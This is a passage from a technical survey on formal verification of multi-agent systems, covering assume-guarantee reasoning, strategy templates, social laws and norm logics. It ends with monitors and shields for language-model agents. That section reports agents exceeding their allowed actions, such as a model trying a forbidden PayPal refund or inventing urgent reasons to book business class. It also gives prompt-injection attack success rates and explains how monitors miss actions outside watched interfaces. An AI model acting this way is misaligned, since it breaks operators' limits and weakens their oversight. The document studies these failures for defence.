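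### Checking one agent at a time

When the other agents follow their modules, the conformance check may have to explore the whole arena. With assume-guarantee reasoning, the analyst avoids this by checking one agent together with a small module that summarises the others, and then showing that the others behave as the summary allows.

For agent 0 in the token ring, the only relevant fact about the others is when y₂ is true. This module summarises them:

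```
module rest controls y₂
init
  :: ⊤  ⇝ y₂′ := ⊤
update
  :: y₂ ⇝ y₂′ := ⊥
  :: ¬x₀ ∧ ¬y₀ ∧ ¬y₂ ⇝ y₂′ := ⊤
  :: ¬y₂ ⇝ skip
```

The summary allows the token to return at any time after agent 0 has passed it on, or never. Together with agent 0's module, it can reach only the valuations {y₂}, {x₀}, {y₀} and ∅, so agent 0 never uses the resource while passing the token on. In a ring of 100 agents, the summary would still give four valuations, whereas the full ring would have 200.

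A summary must allow everything that the other agents can do. If it allows more, a requirement that holds with the summary still holds in the real system, but a failure may be a false alarm. For example, if the summary let y₂ change freely, it would allow the run {y₂}, {y₀, y₂}, {x₀, y₀}, which violates the requirement but cannot occur in the ring.

The same reasoning works for abilities. If agent i can force φ against a summary that allows extra moves, it can also force φ against the real agents, provided its strategy uses only information it will have in the full system. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) proposes two schemes of this kind for ATL* with limited observation. An earlier scheme for ATL assumed that agents observe everything.

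### Circular assumptions

We still have to show that agents 1 and 2 obey the summary. They do so only if agent 0 handles the token properly, keeping y₀ true for only one round at a time. If y₀ stayed true, they could pass a second token round the ring and set y₂ to true too early. But as the false alarm shows, agent 0 handles the token properly only if agents 1 and 2 obey the summary, so the two conditions depend on each other.

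Such an argument can be wrong. Suppose x and y both start false, agent 1's only update command is y ⇝ x′ := ⊤, and agent 2's is x ⇝ y′ := ⊤. Agent 1 satisfies F y → F x, and agent 2 satisfies F x → F y, but this doesn't imply that x and y both become true. Each agent can set its variable to true only if the other's is already true, so both stay false forever.

For safety properties, the circle is harmless if each assumption concerns only earlier rounds. Let P be the rule for one side and Q the rule for the other. Both rules hold forever under two conditions:

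- P and Q hold in round 0.
- If P and Q have both held up to round t, each side's next move keeps its own rule in round t + 1.

The proof is by induction, since neither side can be the first to break its rule. The second condition is natural in SRML, because a move can depend only on earlier valuations. In a language where one component can wait for another's new value within the same round, one must also rule out circular waiting. The ring meets both conditions. By the same induction, it is enough to check that each agent obeys its module assuming the others have obeyed theirs so far.

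The induction fails for "eventually", because a promise to act at some later time need not be due in any particular round. Mansky and Gunter, in *Using Locales to Define a Rely-Guarantee Temporal Logic*, give a rule that also covers such properties. They distinguish what an agent can guarantee from what it will guarantee with the strategy it actually has. In their example, agents A and B each have a switch, and a light changes whenever exactly one of them presses. Neither agent alone can make the light stay on from some point onwards. But if A can rely on B to stop pressing eventually, A will succeed by pressing whenever the light is off. (The transition function printed in the paper instead turns the light on whenever both agents act alike, and A's strategy would then fail.)

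Their rule combines two groups of agents, A and B, that have no members in common. Each group has a property it relies on and a property it guarantees when it can do so. The side conditions are:

- rely_A and guarantee_A together imply rely_B.
- rely_B and guarantee_B together imply rely_A.

A and B together therefore provide both guarantees if the agents outside the two groups ensure rely_A, whatever A and B do. The argument goes from rely_A, which neither group has to supply, to guarantee_A, then rely_B, and finally guarantee_B. Mansky and Gunter developed the logic and its proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle.

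In the example of the two waiting agents, agent 1 relies on F y and guarantees F x, while agent 2 relies on F x and guarantees F y. Both side conditions hold, but no outside agent controls y, so none can ensure F y, and the false conclusion does not follow.

### The voting experiment

*STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) describes a tool that constructs the summaries automatically. The tool combines the modules that interact closely with the agent under examination and discards every variable that this agent does not read. It also removes the influence of all agents outside this combination, except the one under examination. The resulting module allows at least as much behaviour as the original ones.

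The modules in this tool are asynchronous so, unlike in SRML, agents need not all move in every round. The tool's logic therefore has no X operator. Strategies are memoryless and depend only on what the agent observes locally.

The experiment concerns voters and a coercer. Each voter votes for candidate 1 or 2, either tells the coercer about the vote or refuses, and then waits to learn whether the coercer will punish her. The tool checked whether voter 1 can ensure that she is punished only if she voted for candidate 1. It ran this check both on the whole system and on voter 1 together with a summary of the others.

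| Voters | States, whole system | Result | States, with summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | yes, under 0.1 s | 161 | yes, under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,167 | yes, 0.8 s | 1,127 | yes, under 0.1 s |
| 4 | about 279,000 | out of memory | 7,889 | yes, 0.8 s |
| 5 | out of memory | none | about 55,200 | yes, 11 s |

The times are for an approximation method. A simple depth-first search for a strategy took less than 0.1 seconds in every case that fitted in memory.

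Each additional voter multiplies the number of states by 23 in the whole system and by 7 in the summarised one. The summarised system therefore still grows exponentially, but more slowly, and in this experiment using it allowed two more voters to be included.

The property was also easy to satisfy, because Voter 1 votes before any punishment and can satisfy it by voting for candidate 1. Kurpiewski and colleagues point out that the group consisted of a single voter, so a common goal did not have to be divided into separate goals for its members. For larger groups, the method requires this division, and the user has to supply a goal for each part. The experiment did not test how well this works.

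## Other ways to restrict strategies, and how restrictions are chosen

A module restricts an agent's next move according to the current valuation. Other formalisms limit how often an agent may make a move, allow for different kinds of agent, or impose a law on all agents at once. The token ring is a small enough example to use for comparing them. In it, xᵢ means that agent i is using the shared resource, and yᵢ means that it is passing the token on.

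### Strategy templates

Solving a game against an opponent normally yields one winning strategy. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, compute a strategy template instead, which is a set of LTL formulas that describes infinitely many winning strategies at once. A strategy follows the template if every run it can produce satisfies the formulas. If e means "the run now takes step e", the formulas have three forms:

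- Unsafe steps: G¬e. The agent must never take e.
- Co-live steps: FG¬e. The agent may take e only finitely often.
- Live groups: GF src(H) → GF H, where H is a set of steps and src(H) is true in the states where these steps start. If the run visits such a state infinitely often, it must take some step in H infinitely often.

Each form gives a different restriction on agent 0 in the ring.

| Template | Effect on agent 0 | Can a module express it? |
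|---|---|---|
| {x₀} → {x₀} is unsafe | It must leave the resource after one round | Yes, by changing the guard of "start or continue" from y₂ ∨ x₀ to y₂ |
| {y₂} → {x₀} is co-live | It may enter the resource only finitely often | Only with a fixed maximum number of entries |
| {x₀} → {y₀} forms a live group | It may stay for any finite time but must then leave | Only with a fixed deadline |

Modules fail on the last two because, with finitely many valuations, a module that allows every finite number of entries also allows infinitely many, and one that allows stays of every finite length also allows infinite stays.

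A designer writes a module by hand, whereas the algorithm computes a template from the agent's goal. For goals of the form "never leave this set of states", forbidding the unsafe steps still allows every winning strategy. Live groups, however, can exclude some winning strategies. For example, an agent that must visit state d infinitely often may be able to go from state a either straight to d or to b, where the opponent sends it to d or back to a. The template makes a → d a live group. The agent also wins if it always tries b first and goes straight to d only if the opponent sends it back. The template excludes this strategy because the agent never takes a → d if the opponent always moves from b to d.

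In return, templates are easy to combine. The algorithm computes one template per goal, joins the formulas, and checks for conflicts, such as a state whose only remaining steps are unsafe or co-live. In the ring, a conflict could arise if one template requires agent 0 to keep entering the resource whenever it is offered the token, while another allows only finitely many entries. The algorithm then adds the requirement that the run eventually stops visiting the state in conflict, here {y₂}, and starts again. Agent 0 can satisfy this requirement by entering once and never leaving, which a designer is unlikely to want.

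Because templates omit some winning strategies, the method can miss a solution, but it missed none in the 1,400 benchmark games on which Anand and colleagues tested their tool, PeSTel. When all the goals were known in advance, PeSTel was faster than the established solver GenZiel in more than 90% of cases. When goals arrived one at a time, its advantage grew as more arrived, because it could keep the earlier templates.

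### Templates on moving robots

Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, use templates to control a robot or car among others whose goals it does not know. One of their rules resembles mutual exclusion in the ring: two robots must not be in region 1 together. The method first computes a template from a game in which the robot and its surroundings take turns. During operation, the controller repeats four steps:

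1. It lists what the other agents might do next, which are their possible intents.
2. For each intent, it looks up the template in the resulting state. A live step supplies a target for the robot. If there is none, the controller picks a step that is neither unsafe nor co-live.
3. The unsafe and co-live steps supply regions to avoid. This is stricter than the template, which allows co-live steps finitely often.
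4. It plans a trajectory for each intent and weights the intents by their estimated probability. All these trajectories must begin with the same control inputs, because the robot does not yet know which intent is the real one.

The optimisation problem in step 4 is the contingency game. At the longest planning horizon tested, the new solver took 0.04 seconds on average for a lane merge and 0.008 seconds for a pedestrian crossing. The competing solvers took between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds.

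In the hardware test, a robot had to reach region 1, which a second robot entered after 12 seconds and later left. Without the contingency game, the first robot drove straight in and ended up there with the second. With the game, it anticipated the other's move, approached region 2 instead, and reached region 1 sooner once the other had gone. A highway simulation compared the method with ordinary model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. With a short horizon, the ordinary controller pulled out in front of a faster car and forced it to brake, while the contingency controller stayed in its lane.

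These are single scripted scenarios. The robot controller was "context-triggered" in both versions of the hardware test, so the comparison measures the value of anticipating other agents rather than the value of templates. The formal guarantee also applies only to the turn-taking game and has not yet been extended to the robot. On the robot, a region to avoid takes effect only when the estimated probability of the relevant situation passes a threshold, and the solver treats constraints as penalties.

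### Capacity profiles

*Capacity ATL* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption behind modules that everyone knows what an agent can do. Each agent secretly has one capacity from a known list and keeps it throughout the game. The capacity determines which actions the agent can use and must leave it at least one action in every state. Capacities can represent versions of a protocol, types of robot or attackers with different skills.

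Suppose agent 1 in the ring is either a user, which always enters the resource for exactly one round, or a passer, which never enters. A single module with the moves of both types would let agent 1 enter on one circuit and pass on the next. Under capacities, agent 1 cannot mix the two types, so agent 0 knows which type it is as soon as agent 1 has had the token once. The logic expresses this with an operator K for knowledge about capacities. For example, K⁰(1 ↦ user) means that agent 0 knows agent 1 is a user.

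Observation can only rule types out. If the second type were a "flexible" agent that may enter or pass each time, a single pass would show that agent 1 was flexible, but no number of entries could prove that it was a user.

SRML can imitate the restriction itself with an extra variable, hidden from the other agents, that agent 1 sets in round 0 and never changes. Capacities add a way to ask what the other agents can find out. In ordinary ATL with full observation, an agent that has a strategy for a goal always has one that depends only on the current state. In Capacity ATL, an agent can also need memory, because past moves carry information about types. Ballot and colleagues define the logic but give no model-checking algorithm for it.

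### Social laws

A designer can also impose a law on the whole system without changing the agents' programs. In its simplest form, a social law is a set of forbidden transitions. A system with such laws, or norms, is called a normative system. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) cites a 1992 paper on how to synthesise "useful" social laws for artificial societies, so the idea is over thirty years old.

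*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) uses a definition from van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007). A behavioural constraint η assigns to each action α and agent a the set η(α, a) of states in which a may not perform α. It must leave every agent at least one action in every state. A social law is a pair (φ, η), where φ is the property that η is meant to ensure. The law is effective if φ is true in every state that can be reached through the transitions η allows.

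A module can express any such constraint by strengthening guards, adding variables where needed to distinguish states that have the same valuation. Researchers on social laws also study which transitions to forbid so that the property holds and the agents can still reach their goals. The second condition is needed because a law that forbids almost everything may make the property hold but prevent the agents from doing anything useful.

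In the ring, suppose the token must keep circulating and each agent wants to use the resource infinitely often.

| Forbidden steps | Must the token circulate? | Who can ensure infinitely many uses? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | agent 0 |
| agent 0's stay, {x₀} → {x₀} | no | agent 1 |
| all three stays | yes | every agent |
| all three entries into the resource | yes | nobody |

Only the third law works, and no smaller law would. If an agent can enter and the law allows it to stay, it can stay forever, so the law must forbid every stay.

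The law also forbids stays of two or three rounds, which do no harm. A designer could add a few counter variables to allow stays of up to ten rounds, but eleven would work just as well, so there is no least restrictive law. The least restrictive solution is a live group for each agent, which a set of forbidden transitions cannot express.

A designer may not have a model of the system from which to compute a law. For such cases, *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) considers how to construct norms, or change existing ones as little as possible, from recorded traces of behaviour, each labelled by whether it meets the system's objective.

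### What a tighter module does to equilibria

Removing moves can break a property that holds on every equilibrium run, because an agent may have needed a removed move to protect itself, but it cannot break a property that holds on every legal run.

Suppose each agent in the ring has the goal GF(xᵢ ∨ yᵢ), which means having the token infinitely often. The bad equilibrium is the run {y₂}, {x₀}, {x₀}, …, in which agent 0 keeps the token and the others starve. Changing one guard in agent 0's module, as in the first row of the template table, makes this run illegal. But the run {y₂}, {x₀}, {y₀}, {x₁}, {x₁}, … then becomes an equilibrium. Agent 1 keeps the token, agent 0 can no longer prevent this by keeping the token first, and agent 2 never gets a choice. Agent 0 reached its goal in every equilibrium before the change, but now it may starve.

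Tightening agent 1's module as well only moves the problem to agent 2. When all three modules forbid staying, every legal run circulates, so all agents reach their goals whatever they do. This removes the bad equilibrium without creating another.

Tightening can also remove every equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, agent 1 has the goal GF(p ↔ q) and agent 2 has the goal GF¬(p ↔ q). Both can succeed if they can set p and q freely. Without any update commands in either module, p and q keep their initial values forever by default, so they either always match or always differ. The losing agent could have won by choosing the other initial command, so the game has no equilibrium and every property passes A-Nash vacuously.

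Freezing only q does not have this effect. Agent 1 can still alternate p, and both agents reach their goals.

No tightening can remove every equilibrium from the ring, because only one agent has a choice at a time. In a game of this kind with LTL goals, at any point either an agent can force its goal or the others can jointly prevent it. The agents are therefore in equilibrium if each follows a winning strategy from the moment it has one, and the others punish anyone who departs from the resulting run by blocking that agent's goal. They can do this to any agent that loses on the run, because it never had a winning strategy along it. The argument does not apply to the coin game, where agents choose simultaneously.

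### Logics in which the rules change

To compare laws, an analyst can edit the model and check it again each time. Several recent logics put the edit into the formula.

ATL-D, the logic in *I Would If I Could*, adds two operators to ATL. The formula [φ : α → A]⁺ψ means that ψ holds after the agents in A receive action α in every state where φ is true. With a minus sign, the agents lose α in those states. If "stay" is the action of remaining in the resource, the successful law for the ring becomes

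[x₀ : stay → {0}, x₁ : stay → {1}, x₂ : stay → {2}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F(x₀ ∨ y₀).

It means that after this change, agent 0 will always get the token again, whatever anyone does. Galimullin and colleagues prove that ATL-D can express the effectiveness of any social law on a finite model if each state has its own name.

In the logic, if an update would remove all of an agent's actions in some state, the agent keeps all of them there. Revoking both "stay" and "pass" at {x₀} therefore changes nothing at {x₀}. Deleting both commands from an SRML module, however, would keep agent 0 in the resource permanently. A designer who moves a law from one formalism to the other has to check such cases.

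An extension, ATEL-D, covers agents with limited observation, for whom a change of rules also conveys information. In one example, two robots carrying an oxygen tank have to move in the same direction. If the second robot is given the ability to go right everywhere, they cannot reach the patient's room in one step, because they are unsure where they are. If it is given this ability only in the salon, and both robots are told about the condition, they learn that they are in the salon and can go straight to the room.

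*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes LAMB, whose operators make smaller edits to the model. One changes the truth value of a variable in a named state, another redirects a transition, and a third adds a state. In LAMB, every agent always has every action available, so a law against staying would take the transition that loops from {x₀} to itself and redirect it to {y₀}. Redirecting transitions lets LAMB express properties that ATL with named states cannot, but changing truth values alone does not.

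In both logics the analyst makes the change before play continues. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) lets players change the rules during the run. In each round a "demon" may permanently remove transitions up to a given total cost, but must leave every state at least one way out. A "traveller" then moves along a remaining transition. An "angel" adds transitions in the same way. In the ring, let the traveller stand for all three agents and let each removal cost 1. With a budget of 1 per round, the demon can remove agent 0's stay, then agent 1's, then agent 2's, each before the token reaches that agent. After three rounds the whole law is in place.

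| Logic | Who changes what | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL-D | the analyst grants or revokes actions | P-complete |
| ATEL-D | the same, with limited observation | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| LAMB | the analyst edits values, transitions and states | P-complete |
| Strategic Deconstruction Logic | the demon removes transitions | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategic Construction Logic | the angel adds transitions | PSPACE-complete |
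| Strategic Update Logic | both act at once | in EXPSPACE |

The complexity of model checking rises in the last three rows because the algorithm has to track which transitions exist. A demon alone can only shrink the model, which limits the number of changes along a run. With both an angel and a demon, a run can pass through exponentially many different models. In the older Obstruction Logic, removed transitions return after each move, and model checking takes polynomial time.

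For both ATL-D and LAMB, checking whether a proposed change makes a formula true takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any change of at most a given size does so is NP-complete. All these results assume an input that lists every state, so the polynomial bounds do not carry over to arenas of modules.

### Changing the rules or changing the incentives

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes two ways of enforcing a norm. Regimentation makes the unwanted behaviour impossible, as a tighter module does, while sanctioning allows the behaviour but penalises it.

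One form of regimentation gives a forbidden move no effect, so the system stays in the same state. This cannot prevent long stays in the ring, because the unwanted move there is to stay in the same state, so the rule has to make the agent leave.

For sanctions, Galimullin and colleagues use a triple (φ, 𝒜, 𝒮). If the agents perform a combination of actions from 𝒜 in a state where φ is true, they reach a copy of the usual next state in which the fines in 𝒮 are also true. In the ring, let the fine fᵢ be true whenever agent i has just stayed in the resource for another round. All the old runs remain possible, so the fine matters only if the agents care about it, and how much they care decides whether it works:

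- Suppose agent i's goal becomes GF(xᵢ ∨ yᵢ) ∧ FG¬fᵢ, "have the token infinitely often and pay only finitely many fines". If every agent plans to enter and never leave, agent 0 pays forever and misses its goal. But if it left, agent 1 would keep the token, and agent 0 would miss its goal anyway. The starving run is still an equilibrium, and now even agent 0 fails.
- Suppose instead that each agent would rather lose the token than pay fines forever. An agent that stays forever can then always do better by leaving, and no such run is an equilibrium.

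The designer therefore has to know how much the agents value the token. Hyland and others studied this problem in 2024 as incentive design, in which the designer adjusts the weights that agents attach to certain facts so that rational agents bring about a temporal goal.

An advantage of changing the rules is that the designer doesn't need this knowledge. The law against staying works for agents with any goals, including agents that choose badly or that the designer has misunderstood. But someone must be able to block the moves, and the law also stops an agent that has a good reason to stay for a second round. Incentives let such an agent stay if it pays, and the designer only needs to detect a long stay, not prevent it. But the result then depends on the agents' goals, their rationality and which equilibrium they play. Mutual exclusion needs a rule, because a single violation may do the damage.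 A fine is better for long stays, which are a matter of degree, if the designer has a fair idea of its effect.

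## What a module check can show about learned and language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next. It usually acts by writing a tool call, a structured request with arguments that tells other software to do something, such as book a flight or update a database. These agents sometimes violate the limits they are given. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a user's PayPal account, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Modules can express such limits, but a successful check of modules proves a theorem about a mathematical game. That theorem applies to a deployed agent only if several further premises are true.

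### The argument

Suppose a model checker reports that a requirement φ holds on every legal run of an arena. The real system then satisfies φ if:

- the modules state the limits that people intended;
- the variables capture the relevant facts;
- the agent conforms to its module;
- the arena covers the other agents and the environment;
- the checker is correct.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts its conclusion must doubt a premise. If φ holds only on equilibrium runs, the argument also needs the premise that the agents pursue the stated goals and settle on the same equilibrium.

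### A module for approved writes

Consider an agent that may write to a customer database only while it holds an approval. The agent controls w, which is true when it writes. An approver controls a, which is true while the approval is in force. The obvious module is:

```
module writer controls w
init
  :: ⊤ ⇝ w′ := ⊥
update
  :: a ⇝ w′ := ⊤
  :: ⊤ ⇝ w′ := ⊥
```

The update commands translate into a ∧ Xw and ¬Xw. Since the second command is always enabled, the no-command case never arises, and the formula simplifies to

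TH(writer) = ¬w ∧ G(Xw → a).

The requirement G(w → a), "the agent never writes without an approval", fails on the legal run ∅, {a}, {w}, …. The agent reads the approval in round 1 and writes in round 2, the same round in which the approver withdraws it.

The approver can prevent this by giving notice. Let r mean that the approval is about to end:

```
module approver controls a, r
init
  :: ⊤  ⇝ a′ := ⊥; r′ := ⊥
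update
  :: ¬a ⇝ a′ := ⊤; r′ := ⊥
  :: a  ⇝ r′ := ⊤
  :: r  ⇝ a′ := ⊥; r′ := ⊥
  :: ⊤  ⇝ skip
```

In the writer's module, the guard a becomes a ∧ ¬r, so TH(writer) is now ¬w ∧ G(Xw → (a ∧ ¬r)). The approver's module implies G((a ∧ ¬r) → Xa), because an approval without notice lasts at least one more round. Whenever the agent writes, a ∧ ¬r was true one round earlier, so a is still true. The requirement now holds on every legal run.

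### Stating the intended limits

Most limits are written only in prose, and a checker cannot detect a bad translation into formulas because it only compares formulas with one another. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn a company's manual into LTL rules for tool calls. One model writes the rules, a second generates sample runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a third resolves disagreements. Agreement at the end is evidence that the translation is correct but, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove it. Compliance dropped when weaker models translated the manual.

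The best reply is that one can test a formal text in ways that one cannot test prose. The first version of the writer module looked right, but checking it against the requirement exposed the mistake. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can review it. But such tests catch only the mistakes that the examples or requirements happen to cover.

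### Facts that the variables omit

Suppose the approver allows the agent to correct a customer's address, and the agent deletes the customer's record instead. Both acts produce the same run, ∅, {a}, {a, w}, …. Every formula over a, r and w therefore has the same value for both, so no check of these modules can distinguish the correction from the deletion. Anand and colleagues found a similar fault in SOP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that follow written procedures. Its evaluator ignores the arguments of tool calls, so it accepts some incorrect runs.

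A designer can add the missing fact, for example by replacing w with one variable for changing an address and another for deleting a record, each with its own approval. A few Boolean variables cannot represent arguments that are numbers or arbitrary strings, so Xiao and colleagues allow numerical conditions. One of their rules requires an approval before any refund and limits the refund to $42, so the monitor blocks a $50 refund even after an approval.

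The variables must also match what happens in the world. If w records only calls to the write tool and the agent can also run shell commands, it can change the database while w stays false. If the software sets a to true whenever the agent reports an approval, the agent in effect controls a. This problem arises in practice, as Anand and colleagues observed agents that often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. Their own system takes the reason from the user's request, before the agent makes its first call.

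Rules about tool calls cannot prevent some kinds of harm. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in emails and other tool outputs. Their rules block a call with side effects if its target comes from such text and is not legitimate for the task. Across 22 models, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks the rules missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted a certain reply to the user. In the rest, all the tool calls' arguments were legitimate values.

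The premise is therefore easiest to defend for a narrow requirement about actions that pass through a known interface.

### The other agents and the environment

The proof for the writer relied on the approver's module. If an administrator deletes an approval without notice, the writer may violate G(w → a) even though it conforms to its own module. Kamath and colleagues' system looks up facts, such as the owner of an order, before it accepts a call, and they similarly assume that no other process changes those facts.

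An analyst can avoid the assumption by letting the approver set a and r freely in the check. Then only a weaker requirement holds, that an approval without notice was in force one round before each write. The full requirement would hold only if the database itself tested the approval at the moment of writing.

Another option is to keep the assumption and monitor whether it holds. Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract, pairing an assumption about the environment with a guarantee from the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee may be that the agent stays within them. The monitor evaluates the assumption and the guarantee separately, so an operator can see whether the agent or its environment failed.

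### The checker

A checker may contain errors, and so may the theory behind it, as the published module formula showed. With language models, the parser that reads their text is another source of error. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) first found that one model reached agreement in 70% of negotiations. A new run with a corrected parser gave 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were agreements the parser had missed, which puts the rate at about 97%.

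However, an analyst doesn't have to trust a single program. They can replay a counterexample by hand and repeat a positive result with a second checker. They can also test a checker by adding a deliberate fault. For example, if they delete ¬r from the writer's guard, a correct checker should find the run ∅, {a}, {a, r}, {w}, ….

### Why enumeration cannot prove conformance

Checking every reachable pair of internal state and valuation can prove conformance for a finite machine. A language-model agent's next call depends on all the text in the model's context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible texts of only 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one.

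Random sampling adds to the difficulty. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so if the software samples from the whole distribution, the agent could make any tool call it can write. In the strict sense used for machines, such an agent conforms only to a module that forbids none of these calls. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but there are still an enormous number of inputs to check.

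Testing gives statistical evidence instead. If 300 independent sessions contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, a rate of 1% would still mean about 100 violations daily. The estimate applies only to sessions like those in the test. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any guard followed a shop's policy in 93% of 115 ordinary customer-service tasks, but in only 24% of 17 tasks where the user pursued a forbidden goal.

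According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, verifying a whole system in advance is currently impractical if it contains a large language model. The alternatives are to verify a simpler model of the agent or to check its behaviour as it happens.

### Abstraction to a small model

An abstraction replaces the agent with a small transition system. Like the summaries used to check one agent at a time, it must allow everything the agent can do. For an unrestricted language model, the only abstraction that is clearly safe allows every call at every point, and checking it proves almost nothing. An abstraction built from recorded behaviour is more informative, but it may leave out something the agent can do but has not done yet.

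The result of a check can depend heavily on how the model is constructed. In one applied case, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) verified a designed model of the suborbital rocket Perun, without a language model. A state contains the time, velocity, position and orientation, and the rocket can keep its engine running or disengage it. The transition probabilities are relative frequencies in data from test flights and a simulator, so a transition that never occurs in the data counts as impossible.

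One property was that the rocket can ensure, with probability at least 0.5, that it stays close to its planned trajectory whenever the engine is disengaged. The answer changed with the length of the time step:

| Time step | States | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,102 | yes |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | no |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | yes |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | no |

Another property was that the rocket can finish on course with probability at least 0.5. The checker returned "yes" with the longest step, "no" with the next two, and no answer within four hours with the shortest.

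In a model without probabilities, the rocket could ensure that it finished on course at every step length, but in the model with probabilities it could not do so even at a threshold of 0.9 for the three step lengths where the checker returned an answer. A strategy that succeeds in all weather would succeed with probability 1, so the model without probabilities presumably lets the rocket choose outcomes that should depend on the weather. The checker may have answered every question correctly, but its answers cannot show how the real rocket will behave until somebody has justified one of the models.

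### Monitors and shields

A monitor follows an actual run and reports the first illegal step. Since obedience to a module is a safety property, every breach is detectable after finitely many rounds. The guarantee covers only monitored runs, and the agent may already have deleted the record by the time the monitor reports the breach.

Monitors are useful for evaluation because they can catch an agent that reaches the right result in a forbidden way. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task all four times without breaking a rule. This result overstates the problem, because one rule about form is enough to explain it. The rule forbids the agent to address the user and call a tool in the same turn, and 97–99% of its successful runs broke it.

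A shield checks each proposed call and blocks illegal ones before they take effect. Kamath and colleagues give a solver the record of past calls, the proposed call and the rules. If some continuation satisfies all the rules, the call goes ahead; otherwise the system discards it and the language model generates another. They prove that an accepted call never turns a compliant record into a non-compliant one. *VIGIL* (2026) likewise uses one solver query per decision for agent "skills". *LogicGuard* (2025) applies critics based on temporal logic to language-model planners in simulated environments, including Minecraft.

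A shield can also intervene while the model is writing. Anand and colleagues change the probability p(τ) of each possible next token τ as follows:

- It becomes 0 if τ can lead only to the names of unsafe tools or completes an unsafe argument.
- It becomes p(τ) + ηb if τ continues a recommended call.
- Otherwise it stays the same.

The system then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant η sets the strength of the push, and b grows with every step in which the agent does not make the recommended call. The complete call still needs a final check, because two arguments may be acceptable separately but not together.

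If every action passes through a correct shield and the variables have the right values, the agent conforms to its module by construction, whatever language model it contains. Its strategy is also legal off the path of play, since the shield works after every history. The module is then a correct abstraction of the shielded agent. If shields or other controls also make the other agents conform to their modules, requirements proved for all legal runs carry over to the real system. Results about abilities do not carry over, which is true of any conforming agents. Equilibrium results do not either, because a shield does not give an agent goals or good judgement.

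### What blocking leaves the agent to do

A blocked call changes nothing, so it has the same effect as a skip command. Blocking is therefore enough to enforce the writer module, which always allows the agent not to write, but not a module that forces a move. In the earlier deadline module, y must become true after two rounds in which it was false. A shield can reject every other move, but it cannot ensure that y becomes true unless it makes the move itself. Xiao and colleagues allow a rule to require a particular next call and reject all others. If the agent never makes that call, the session ends with the requirement unmet.

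An agent may also keep proposing a call that the shield has just rejected, as Anand and colleagues observed with guards that only block. In the healthcare tasks of Xiao and colleagues, the completion rate for permitted tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a block, although it could have.

Anand and colleagues therefore combine blocking with advice. They turn the rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their outcomes. They use this game to compute a strategy template of the kind described earlier, which marks calls as unsafe or as progress towards a duty the agent has yet to fulfil. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the booking, cites the rule and suggests the distance check.

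Looking ahead matters because a legal call can lead to a dead end. Suppose an agent must eventually close every ticket it opens but needs a manager's consent to close one. The test used by Kamath and colleagues allows the agent to open a ticket, since the manager might consent. If the manager keeps refusing, the session can never end in compliance with the rules. A game that treats the manager as an opponent would stop the agent from opening that ticket, but it would also block every ticket the manager would have agreed to close.

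In a system with several agents, removing one agent's options also affects how the others can treat it. When the designer of the token ring removed agent 0's option to stay, a new equilibrium appeared in which agent 0 starved.

### Experiments with language-model agents

The main experiments with shields used simulated customer service and office procedures.

| Study and agent | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
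|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail sessions within policy, ordinary users | 93% | 100% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail sessions within policy, hostile users | 24% | 100% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail tasks completed within policy | 77% | 80% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Retail tasks completed within policy | 26% | 53% |
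| Xiao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | 32% | 98% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Permitted tasks completed | 91% | 90% |
| Anand and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini | Airline tasks correct in all five attempts | 34% | 61% |
| Anand and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail tasks correct in all five attempts | 23% | 26% |

The perfect scores in the first two rows mainly show that the shield works as designed, since it enforces the same policy used to judge the sessions. The other two studies use the verdicts of existing benchmarks, so mistakes in the translated rules are possible. The last row shows that an agent can stop breaking rules and still do its job badly.

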